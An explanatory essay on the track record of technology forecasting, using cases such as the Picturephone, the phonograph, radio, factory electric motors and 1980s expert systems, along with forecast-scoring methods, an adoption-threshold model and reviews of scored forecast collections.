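# How well experts have predicted where new technologies first take hold

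## What it means to predict where a technology takes hold

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting which machines and methods people will have, how well they will work and how widely they will be used. It became a regular discipline after the Second World War, and historians of the field often start with *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. Governments use such forecasts to plan research and regulation, and companies to choose investments. For many of these purposes, the useful part of a forecast is which hospitals, trades or households a new technology will reach first and what will go wrong there.

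The definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study by an American scientific advisory body, covers invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion all at once. (Diffusion is the spread of regular use over time, from the first users to the rest.) Everyday forecasts run things together in the same way. "Doctors will be using this by 2030" contains a claim about what the technology can do, a claim about when people will rely on it and a claim about who those people are. Four questions are worth keeping apart:

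1. Feasibility: when can the technology do the task under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it?
2. Adoption: when do people or organisations use it regularly in real work or life?
3. First use: in which application, group of users or sector does regular use begin?
4. First harm: where does it first do damage?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a distinction much like the one between feasibility and adoption. It divides a technology's progress into invention, innovation (turning the invention into a product) and diffusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrated the stages with an example from law, in which a company trains a new language model, somebody builds a legal research tool on top of it, and law firms then adopt the tool in large numbers. Years can pass between stages. The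 stages don't specify which firms go first or who gets hurt, so first use and first harm need separate questions.

### One technology, four answers

Video calling shows how much the answers can differ. On 7 April 1927, reporters in a New York auditorium watched Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, talk to them from Washington (Uenuma, 2020, *The Long History of Video Chats*). The picture travelled only one way. By 1964 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was demonstrating a two-way "Picturephone" at the New York World's Fair. A prediction in the 1930s that video calls would be technically possible within a few decades would have been right.

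AT&T's forecasts of Picturephone adoption were much too high. It began installing an improved model in 1970, and its officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. Chicago, a larger market, peaked at 453 in early 1973, according to the NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*, and AT&T stopped marketing the service that year. Video calling later reached mass use through webcams, Skype in the early 2000s and Apple's FaceTime in 2010. With the pandemic, daily participants in Zoom video meetings rose from 10 million in December 2019 to more than 300 million in April 2020, as reported in Engadget's *Zoom usage peaked at 300 million daily participants in April* (2020). Zoom first called these people users, but later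 clarified that one person attending several meetings in a day counts several times, according to Bloomberg News' *Zoom clarifies it has 300 million 'participants,' not users* (2020).

On first use the record is more mixed. AT&T started with offices. *Prospects for video telephony* (1995), a paper in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, forecast that the main use at home would be routine social calls. This seems about right, since some of the earliest enthusiasts for internet video were expatriates in Silicon Valley who missed their families. But the forecast was early, as the paper presented the technical barriers as already falling in the same year that AT&T withdrew its latest home videophone. *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), a student assessment of the technology's likely effects over the following ten years, considered only calls that link one user to another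 over standard telephone lines. It deliberately excluded conferences among several people, the use that made Zoom famous. In *Poor Connections*, Tollmann traces the growth of such conferences as a business tool to the Gulf War of the early 1990s and the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when executives did not trust air travel.

As for harm, newspaper columnists in the Picturephone years worried about callers seeing them in an old bathrobe. Ackerman and colleagues thought that sexually explicit pay-per-call services might prompt government regulation. By May 2020 the complaint was about security, because strangers were breaking into online classes and meetings. Reuters published *Zoom announces 300 million daily meeting participants despite growing ban list* (2020) while organisations were forbidding their staff to use Zoom. Being seen remained a nuisance, but it was not the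 reason for the bans.

### Integration costs

A laboratory demonstration leaves out some of the expenses of adopting a technology. These integration costs cover everything needed beyond the technology itself to make it useful in a given place: redesigned work, data, training, checking, liability, approval, and often equipment. The 1970 Picturephone needed three pairs of wires to the telephone exchange, where a voice call needed one, and an amplifier every mile along the way. Calls beyond six miles had to be converted to digital signals, which made them somewhat less clear. The person at the other end also needed a set.

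Engineers can sometimes cut these costs by accepting a worse product. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, saw the problem early, and Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* describes fitting the device to the existing telephone network as one of its biggest challenges. AT&T's 1992 home videophone plugged into an ordinary telephone socket, but it showed at most ten frames a second, and only two at the sharpest setting, against about thirty for broadcast television. A rival product of the same year, which turned an Apple Macintosh into a videophone, had a list price of $1,595. Ackerman and colleagues calculated that it also needed about $2,200 of extra cards and other parts, not counting the computer or the digital telephone line.

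Software also has integration costs, though they are harder to see on an invoice. Before a partner at the law firm in the *Jotwell* example can rely on the research tool, somebody must connect it to the firm's files, decide who checks its citations, teach the staff when to distrust it, and agree with the insurer on who pays if a brief goes wrong. Much of this costs the same whether the firm runs ten searches a month or ten thousand, so there is an adoption threshold, a volume of use above which the gains exceed the integration costs.

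Scholars disagree about whether integration costs explain the Picturephone's failure. Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* draws on AT&T's market research and concludes that neither technology nor cost had much to do with it, because most people had little need to see the person they were calling and some disliked it. AT&T's corporate historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, agrees about the dislike but also stresses the price and the lack of other people to call. People made a great many video calls once phones came with cameras and the network was already paid for, which counts against the stronger version of Noll's conclusion. Still, demand at near-zero cost does not prove that there was much demand at $160 a month, and both explanations would account for the lack of orders in 1971.

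### Scoring a forecast

Claims that experts are good or bad at this sort of prediction depend on the scoring method. The Brier score is the standard method for yes-or-no questions with stated probabilities. Brier devised it at the US Weather Bureau and described it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Under older schemes, forecasters there could raise their scores by "hedging" instead of forecasting what they really expected.

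In its common form, the score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe, so hedging doesn't help. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten technologies has a 70% chance of reaching hospitals within five years, and that seven of them do. Stating 70% every time gives an average score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 100% gives 0.30, because each miss adds a full point to the total before averaging, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

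A Brier score, however, needs a probability and doesn't measure order. A rank correlation is better for judging predictions of which uses come first. Spearman's version compares two rankings of the same *n* items with the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

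In an invented case, two forecasters date the arrival of five uses of some technology:

| Use | Observed year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2012 | 2010 | 2015 |
| Q | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 |
| R | 2014 | 2014 | 2017 |
| S | 2018 | 2016 | 2021 |
| T | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |

Forecaster A expected five uses to arrive in the order P, Q, R, S, T, but their observed ranks were 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the five ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 6×4/(5×24) = 0.8. Forecaster B dated every use three years late but got the order exactly right, so B's correlation is 1. A's dates are still closer, off by 1.6 years on average against B's 3. B would have confidently predicted that Q would not arrive by 2010. It did, so a 0% forecast would have earned the worst possible Brier score. Predicting order and predicting timing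 are separate skills, and someone planning where to send inspectors may care much more about the order.

Forecaster A got the first use wrong, since Q beat P, but still scored 0.8 because the correlation covers the whole list. The list also has only five items, so guessing would score 0.8 or better about one time in fifteen (8 of the 120 possible orderings).

### Baselines

A score means little without something to compare it with. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that a forecaster can build up a fine record by predicting only easy things, such as a world population above five billion in ten years. In Brier's own example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time, which takes no skill, would have scored 0.42. The forecasters' error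 was a little under half of that.

One natural baseline for judging technology forecasts is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. It is hard to beat because in any given year most technologies do not reach most places. Someone in 1970 who predicted that almost nobody would own a videophone would have been more accurate than AT&T's planners for decades. But if 2 of 100 candidate uses take hold, a forecaster who gave every use a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, without identifying either of the two.

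Trend extrapolation is the prediction that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. It does well when the forces behind the trend persist, and the best-known case is Moore's law, the steady growth in computer processing power. Before anyone uses a technology, though, there is no usage trend to extend. The forecaster has to extrapolate something else, usually price or performance, and then guess what level will bring people in, taking integration costs into account. Neither trend extrapolation nor a no-change forecast would have helped with Zoom in December 2019. A no-change forecast for the following April would have been 10 million participants, and the actual figure was 300 million.

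### What distorts the grading of old forecasts

Vague wording often makes it impossible to score old forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found many such cases when it looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether it was right depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, gave up on John Naisbitt's because they were also too vague. Forecasters usually don't state their confidence either. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if the claims were made with 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they were made with 90%, and words like "likely" don't settle which. When American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the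 Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", the man who wrote the phrase meant odds of three to one against.

Grading even a clear forecast takes judgement. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study in which the graders treated every forecast as a claim about the year when something would first happen. One forecaster had said in 1975 that certain deep-space tracking stations would have two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna in 1985. The graders marked this wrong by thirteen years because the stations already had them in 1972. Richard Albright, whose work Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's later name) relied on, shared the judgement among a panel of eight experts. *Assessing Kurzweil* regraded the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions because the ratings already online seemed unsatisfactory. A grader of first-use forecasts must also decide whether "in use" means one pilot site or ordinary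 practice. If one pilot site is enough, a forecast of feasibility counts as a successful forecast of adoption.

Famous forecasts cannot show how often experts are wrong, because people choose them by outcome. They collect failures if they think long-range prediction is hopeless and successes if they think it is possible. The Picturephone shows that a technology can be feasible without being widely adopted, but *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) calls the videophone an extreme case. Estimating an error rate requires a collection of forecasts that somebody assembled without knowing the outcomes, or at least without choosing by them.

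Finally, forecasts change what people do. The National Research Council's committee argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it proves accurate. This is sensible advice for planners, but it makes forecasts harder to grade. If a credible warning about harm in one sector leads the regulator to act there, the harm may never arrive, and the warning will be counted as wrong. A forecast can also help make itself true. A network product is worth more when others are expected to join, so a confident forecast can persuade people to subscribe. AT&T's 1970 forecast of a million subscribers might have come closer to being true if enough customers had believed it.

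## Past technologies whose first uses were not the ones predicted

AT&T's planners chose a use for the Picturephone that people eventually adopted, but they were decades early. Forecasters have also named uses that never amounted to much while the technology took hold somewhere else. A regulator who believes a forecast of the wrong use watches the wrong industry, while one who believes a forecast with the right use and the wrong date watches the right industry too soon and may have stopped looking by the time the technology takes hold there. Several forecasts now famous as blunders were accurate about the first use, but the people who made them failed to foresee something bigger later on.

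### Phonographs, radios and computers

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 and published a list of its future uses the following year. According to History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph*, the list began with letter writing and dictation without a stenographer, followed by books that would speak to blind people, the teaching of elocution, the reproduction of music, and a "family record" of sayings. The list appeared in the North American Review's *The Phonograph and its Future*, where Edison complained that the press had confused the public with conjecture and promised to keep to "the actual and the probable". A reader's letter in American Heritage (1986) quotes an 1878 announcement in which Edison called dictation the phonograph's "main utility" and said he was designing the machine accordingly.

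Ten years later Edison, in *The Perfected Phonograph*, declared his predictions "now verified". His evidence was that the improved instrument could do the things on his list, which is a claim about feasibility. Music, which he had put fourth on the list, became the mass market. By 1892 the North American Phonograph Company was advertising a numbered list of musical records, with bands, cornets, banjos and vocalists, in *The Phonogram*, the phonograph companies' trade magazine. The October issue that year still had articles on dictation and on phonographs for the blind, so the industry had not dropped the original plan. Dictation probably did less well because offices already employed stenographers, who could also type the letters, whereas a household that wanted to hear a brass band had no cheap alternative.

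Many of the best-known examples of misjudged technology come from Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), an economist's essay on successful inventions whose uses people failed to anticipate. One example is radio, which Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell to steamship companies, newspapers and navies for sending private messages between points that wires could not connect. Rosenberg considered this the exact opposite of the market that developed, in which one station broadcasts to a large audience. Others shared Marconi's view for a long time. J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said in 1915 that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string wires. A man who later became a leader of the broadcasting industry could think of no regular use for public broadcasting except Sunday sermons.

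Marconi's forecast was right about the first use, however, since ships were among his early customers. The chronology in Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* puts Marconi's reception of a message over two miles in 1896 and the first regular broadcasts to modern vacuum-tube sets in 1920. In between, radio was mostly used to send messages from one point to another. The patent blog IPBiz (2004) objects to Rosenberg's version, arguing that Marconi invented wireless telegraphy and that Reginald Fessenden established the transmission of speech. To predict broadcasting in 1896, a forecaster would have had to foresee at least one more major invention. Carty's forecast is harder to excuse, since his company's parent had just sent speech from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower and regular broadcasting was five years away. David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, did see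 that radio could bring news and music into every household.

Around 1949, people commonly expected computers to do rapid calculation for a few scientific and data-processing jobs, and Thomas Watson senior, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Scientific calculation was one of the first uses. Rosenberg partly defends Watson because the machine of the day was ENIAC, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long and could hardly have been reliable. Watson's mistake was to forecast the market for that machine and not for its successors. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, is harder to defend. In 1956 he said it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever met if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing. Rosenberg also mocks the *New York Times* for suggesting, when Bell Labs made the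 transistor public, only that it might improve hearing aids. But hearing aids were among the first transistor products on sale, so the suggestion was fairly accurate for the next few years.

Rosenberg thinks people tend to see a new technology as a way to fix the weaknesses of the one they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was too rough for a canal. Bell's telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". This habit is a poor guide to what a technology will eventually do, but it often predicts the first use, because the earliest customers tend to be those the old technology serves worst, such as ships at sea, which cannot use a telegraph wire. The phonograph is the exception in this group. Edison also reasoned from the old technology, but few offices would pay to replace their stenographers.

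### Lasers and electric motors

Some forecasts go wrong because the use depends on a second technology that does not yet exist. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered to communications. Lasers have since been used in surgery, precision measurement and compact discs, and Rosenberg considers their effect on telecommunications at least as profound as any of these. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic cable, in 1988, carried 40,000. But the patent department's view remained correct for at least twenty years, because a laser is no use to a telephone company without glass fibre that can carry its light a long way, and the fibre of the early 1960s could not. The first significant application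 of glass fibre was in medicine, where doctors used it to look inside the stomach and gut.

Factory electrification is the best documented case in which experts predicted the right use but underestimated the delay. Before electric motors, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the replacement of this system through the statements of engineers, salesmen and factory managers of the time. Motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. By 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of the motor capacity in American manufacturing, and clothing and textile makers were also early adopters. These trades needed cleanliness, steady speed and easy control. Many small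 users had another reason to choose electricity. The engineer Louis Bell explained in 1891 that it was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power and more expensive for large ones.

Salesmen promoted electric power to factories as a way to save coal. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that many factories installed it because his firm promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. Devine puts a typical saving at 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a good result lowered total costs by less than 1%. The big gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then take down the shafts that had driven the machines, arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers'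 reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to speak at technical meetings, so their results were probably better than average, but even a third of that gain would have been much larger than the saving in coal.

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, took longer to spread. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would "soon" drive even very small machines, but they did not become the usual arrangement until after the First World War, more than a decade later. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still defending group drive, in which one motor turns a short shaft for several machines.

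Several things slowed the adoption of unit drive. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors. Most factories that used motors in 1909 still had to generate their own electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David blamed the slow pace largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The order of adoption supports his explanation. According to figures that Rosenberg takes from David's paper, the early adopters after 1900 were mainly new industries building their first plants, such as tobacco, fabricated metals, transport equipment and electrical machinery. Older industries waited for their buildings to wear out. A forecaster who ranked industries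 in 1895 by how much they stood to gain from electric power would have missed this, because the order of adoption depended on the age of the buildings.

Electricity was also slow to affect national productivity figures. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this acceleration, which came nearly forty years after the first motors, to the new kind of factory that electricity made possible.

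Some engineers recognized the value of the overhead space that electric motors would free. At an 1895 meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one speaker expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials once motors had cleared that space. By 1912, another engineer thought the value of clear headroom too obvious to need comment.

### The expert systems of the 1980s

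Expert systems were programs that applied a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to jobs such as diagnosing an infection or checking a loan application. They were among the first kinds of artificial intelligence that companies sold. Forecasters expected a market of $4 billion, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

Many of the most prominent expert systems were built for medicine. Researchers built systems that advised on infections and on doses of the heart drug digitalis, but found that physicians would ignore the advice unless the program gave a reason for it, so they added explanations. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, many of the resulting systems may have been more valuable to their developers, who could see what the rules were doing, than to doctors. Most were research projects that nobody put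 into practical use.

Expert systems first came into regular use in less glamorous work. XCON took a customer's order for a Digital Equipment Corporation computer and worked out which components the installation needed. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) describes it as still in use and one of the most successful systems in the field's history. Credit card companies were also early users. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) reports that Barclaycard's fraud system found 11 frauds in its first seven days and saved an average of £400 on each card, a rate of about £230,000 a year. In Britain, the working projects that *Expert systems in UK business* describes were mostly small, each taking three months to two years of one person's effort. A later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that British organisations used the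 technology very little, and often for routine work.

*Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995) has the best evidence on what became of the early systems. It traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. The catalogue listed systems that companies had already built and publicised, so the survival rate among all expert system projects, including those that never got past a prototype, was presumably lower.

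Gill found that many systems were abandoned early mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the people who had built it, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities changed. Thorough testing of the software would have revealed little about any of these problems.

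Some of the expert systems that survived ended up serving a different purpose. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems that they had helped develop at Nokia between 1986 and 1990. One, called RFT, was meant to capture the design rules of experienced radio engineers for less experienced ones to use. The team found it relatively easy to make a prototype but extremely difficult to keep the rules up to date. The part that engineers still used in 2002 was the graphical interface for drawing circuits. Nokia Planner was supposed to automate project planning, but its users mostly preferred to move the activities around by hand, and it became a visual planning tool. A system for configuring cables stayed in limited trials until 1996, because its rules could not cover the variety of cables that customers wanted and there was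 no convenient way to correct its proposals. The builders had correctly predicted who would use the systems, but not how. Eight systems at one company, described by their own developers, can't show how common this was, but they fit Gill's finding that the plan for a system usually failed even though the technology worked.

INPUT (1985), a market research firm, warned its clients that expert systems were certain to go through a cycle of being overrated and then undervalued, an idea it took from Ada Lovelace's remarks on Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. It added that nobody could say how far along the cycle the industry was.

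### A threshold for adoption

A simple economic model of the mechanical reaper helps to explain who adopts a new technology first. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick in 1834, but American farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. McCormick sold two in 1840 and 29 in 1843, and in 1859 he and his brothers sold more than 5,000. The traditional explanation is that the Crimean War limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In 1966 Paul David offered another, which Rhodes (2016) summarises in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*. A reaper costs about the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, so it pays only on farms above a certain size, and before the mid-1850s most farms were too small. Farms then grew as grain production moved to the Midwest, and the break-even size fell because railway building raised the wages of the harvest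 workers whom reapers replaced.

The break-even size is the yearly cost of the machine divided by the wages it saves on each acre. The same reasoning applies to any technology that is expensive to fit into a workplace, and it can cover unreliable tools if one adds a term for mistakes. In this simple version, an organisation adopts when

n(v − pL) > F

where *n* is the number of uses per year, *v* the saving per use, *p* the chance of an error, *L* the cost of an error and *F* the yearly integration cost. The product *pL* is the average loss from errors per use. If it is larger than *v*, the tool loses money however often people use it. If it is smaller, dividing *F* by (v − pL) gives the adoption threshold in uses per year.

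Suppose a hospital and a call centre are each considering a tool. The figures are invented.

| | Hospital | Call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year, *n* | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Saving per use, *v* | $20 | $2 |
| Chance of an error, *p* | 1% | 2% |
| Cost of an error, *L* | $1,500 | $20 |
| Average loss from errors per use, *pL* | $15 | $0.40 |
| Net gain per use, *v − pL* | $5 | $1.60 |
| Yearly gain, *n(v − pL)* | $100,000 | $800,000 |
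| Yearly integration cost, *F* | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Adoption threshold, uses per year | 60,000 | 125,000 |
| Decision | declines | adopts |

The call centre adopts the tool, although the tool makes twice as many errors there as in the hospital and saves a tenth as much per use. A forecaster who ranked the two by accuracy or by savings per use would have put the hospital first.

Halving the tool's error rate to 0.5% would raise the hospital's yearly gain to $250,000, which is still too little for it to adopt. The hospital needs a rate below about 0.33%, while the call centre would adopt at any rate below 8%. The hospital could also adopt without any improvement in the tool if the integration cost fell below $100,000. A laboratory test measures *p* and perhaps *v*, so a forecaster who has only the test results is missing at least three of the five numbers.

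### Where the account fits and where it fails

Several of the cases fit the model. A new tobacco plant in 1905 had no shafts to tear out and no old building to write off, so its *F* was lower than an established mill's. Card companies check many transactions, and wrongly querying one does little harm. Doctors see fewer cases, an error can kill a patient, and having to justify each piece of advice makes it more work to use. Rosenberg mentions a similar contrast for the Concorde, which was a spectacular success in flight but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

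These explanations came after the event, though, and a model with five adjustable quantities can fit almost any outcome. If a technology spread slowly, one can always say that *F* must have been high. The model gives a forecast only if someone estimates the quantities beforehand, and none of the forecasters in these cases seems to have done so.

The reaper model did poorly when historians checked it against records of individual farmers. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, analysed a large body of new data on early reaper buyers and found surprisingly many small farmers among them. Farmers shared the machines or sold reaping as a service through local markets and cooperative exchanges. Alan Olmstead had already argued in the 1970s that the break-even calculation should use the total acreage a machine would cut, not the size of its owner's farm. With that change the arithmetic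 still holds, but it no longer predicts who buys first. In the hospital example, four similar hospitals that shared one installation would have 80,000 uses between them and a gain of $400,000, enough to cover the $300,000. But sharing may be harder for hospitals than for farmers. A reaper can move from farm to farm in an afternoon, whereas each hospital has its own records, staff and insurers, so much of *F* may recur at every site.

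Gill's results pose a different problem, because many owners dropped systems that had met their economic objectives. One possible explanation is that companies left out some costs. Keeping skilled developers and maintaining thousands of rules are integration costs that recur every year, so a project could look profitable in its first year but not in its fifth. This explains some of the managerial causes, but not changes in organisational priorities, and it is hard to put a monetary value on users not wanting a system.

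The model also treats adoption as a single decision by one party who gets all the gains and bears all the costs. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes a long stage in which farmers kept both horses and tractors, largely because early tractors could not do every job. A forecaster would need a separate *n* and *v* for each task on the farm. Sellers can also take over part of the cost. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, which lowers *F* for the customer without changing the technology. People who lose from a technology may fight it. In a reply printed with Rosenberg's essay, the economic historian Joel Mokyr noted that neighbours of Barthélemy Thimonnier, the French inventor of a sewing machine, burned down his workshop.

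All five quantities change over time, often faster than experts expect. Olmstead faulted David for assuming that reapers improved little between 1833 and the 1870s, although makers turned a crude, unreliable prototype into well-engineered machinery in that period. The most striking misjudgement in Rosenberg's essay is about performance. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with little more than one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's figure was nearly forty times too high. The committee was too pessimistic about feasibility, and a careful estimate of integration costs would not have corrected that.

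The saving *v* can also fall, because it is measured against an alternative that may improve. Builders of wooden sailing ships made some of their greatest advances between 1850 and 1880, when they already faced competition from iron steamships, and cut crews by two-thirds with labour-saving machinery. Users can also stop needing a tool. At American Express, new users of the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system for card approvals, began after a while to consult its explanations often and later stopped, presumably because they had learned what they could from them.

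The hardest gap to fill is uses that nobody has thought of. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, irregular heartbeat and angina. By the 1990s they were using them for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism, and they had discovered many of these uses only after the drugs entered ordinary practice. Nobody could have assigned a *v* to treating alcoholism when the drugs were new. The threshold can rank only the uses that somebody has already listed, so it works best in the first few years, when the candidate uses are mostly known and the main uncertainty is which will prove worthwhile.

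### The direction of the errors

Rosenberg's cases seem to contradict the common view that experts overrate new technology. Watson, Carty, Aiken and the gas turbine committee all expected too little, while the forecasts for expert systems and the Picturephone were too high. The most likely reason for the difference is how the cases were selected. Rosenberg deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and it was hard to expect too much of inventions that succeeded so greatly. Gill's catalogue and AT&T's subscriber targets start from products that companies were promoting, which were easier to overestimate.

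Luc Soete, an economist who also replied to Rosenberg, suspected the same bias and wanted a fuller list of the major technologies of the past two centuries before drawing conclusions. He also doubted that all forecasts are equally hard. Research on new drugs is largely trial and error, while each generation of computer chips follows fairly directly from the last, so chip experts may be able to predict some way ahead. Rosenberg was more pessimistic and spoke of "ignorance" rather than uncertainty, because decision-makers could not assign even rough probabilities to the eventual uses of the laser or the computer.

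Predicting that an early success will continue is also risky. Rosenberg's *Exploring the Black Box* (1994) mentions a type of radio whose market grew rapidly and then suddenly fizzled. Mokyr noted that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within twelve months, although somebody at each company must have expected them to sell. Almost none of those forecasts will ever appear in an essay on technology, and neither will most of the accurate ones. The speaker who predicted in 1895 that electric cranes would change factory work was right, and INPUT was about right on expert systems in 1985, but neither forecast is as well known as Watson's prediction of a market for a handful of computers.

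## Collections of old technology forecasts, scored

One way to avoid the selection problem is to check every forecast in an old list, including the dull ones. Researchers have done this several times since the 1970s. The share they scored as correct ranges from 10% to 76% across these studies, and much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

### The main collections

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts predicted developments in their own field no better than other people did, and general technical expertise helped little if at all. People who expected things to stay the same did about as well as people who expected change.

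Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, reports that the share of correct predictions ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%. But housing had only 22 predictions and new materials 18. If every area had about 20 predictions and a true success rate of 45%, luck alone would put the middle half of the areas between roughly 37% and 53%, and the actual middle half ranged from 38% to 51%. Luck would seldom produce both extremes at once, but there is little evidence here that most of the areas in between differ in predictability.

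*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of "Okay" or better, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and no more than 50% in each of the other eight fields. Satellite broadcasts direct to the home and pervasive business use of computers were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

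The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce, built the largest collection for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts took forecasts from published documents, looked up whether and when each predicted event had happened, and recorded each forecast's characteristics. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported on the first round in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes, including the maturity and complexity of the technology, and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered shorter time horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting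 when.

The first round had 310 verified forecasts. For a larger study in 2012, the group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Open Philanthropy then paid the same group to study forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used 16 documents from between 1964 and 2000, covering population, energy, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. Of the 761 forecasts clear enough to check, Mullins checked 435 and judged 152 of them correct. The other 326 were left unchecked, mostly for lack of time or reliable records.

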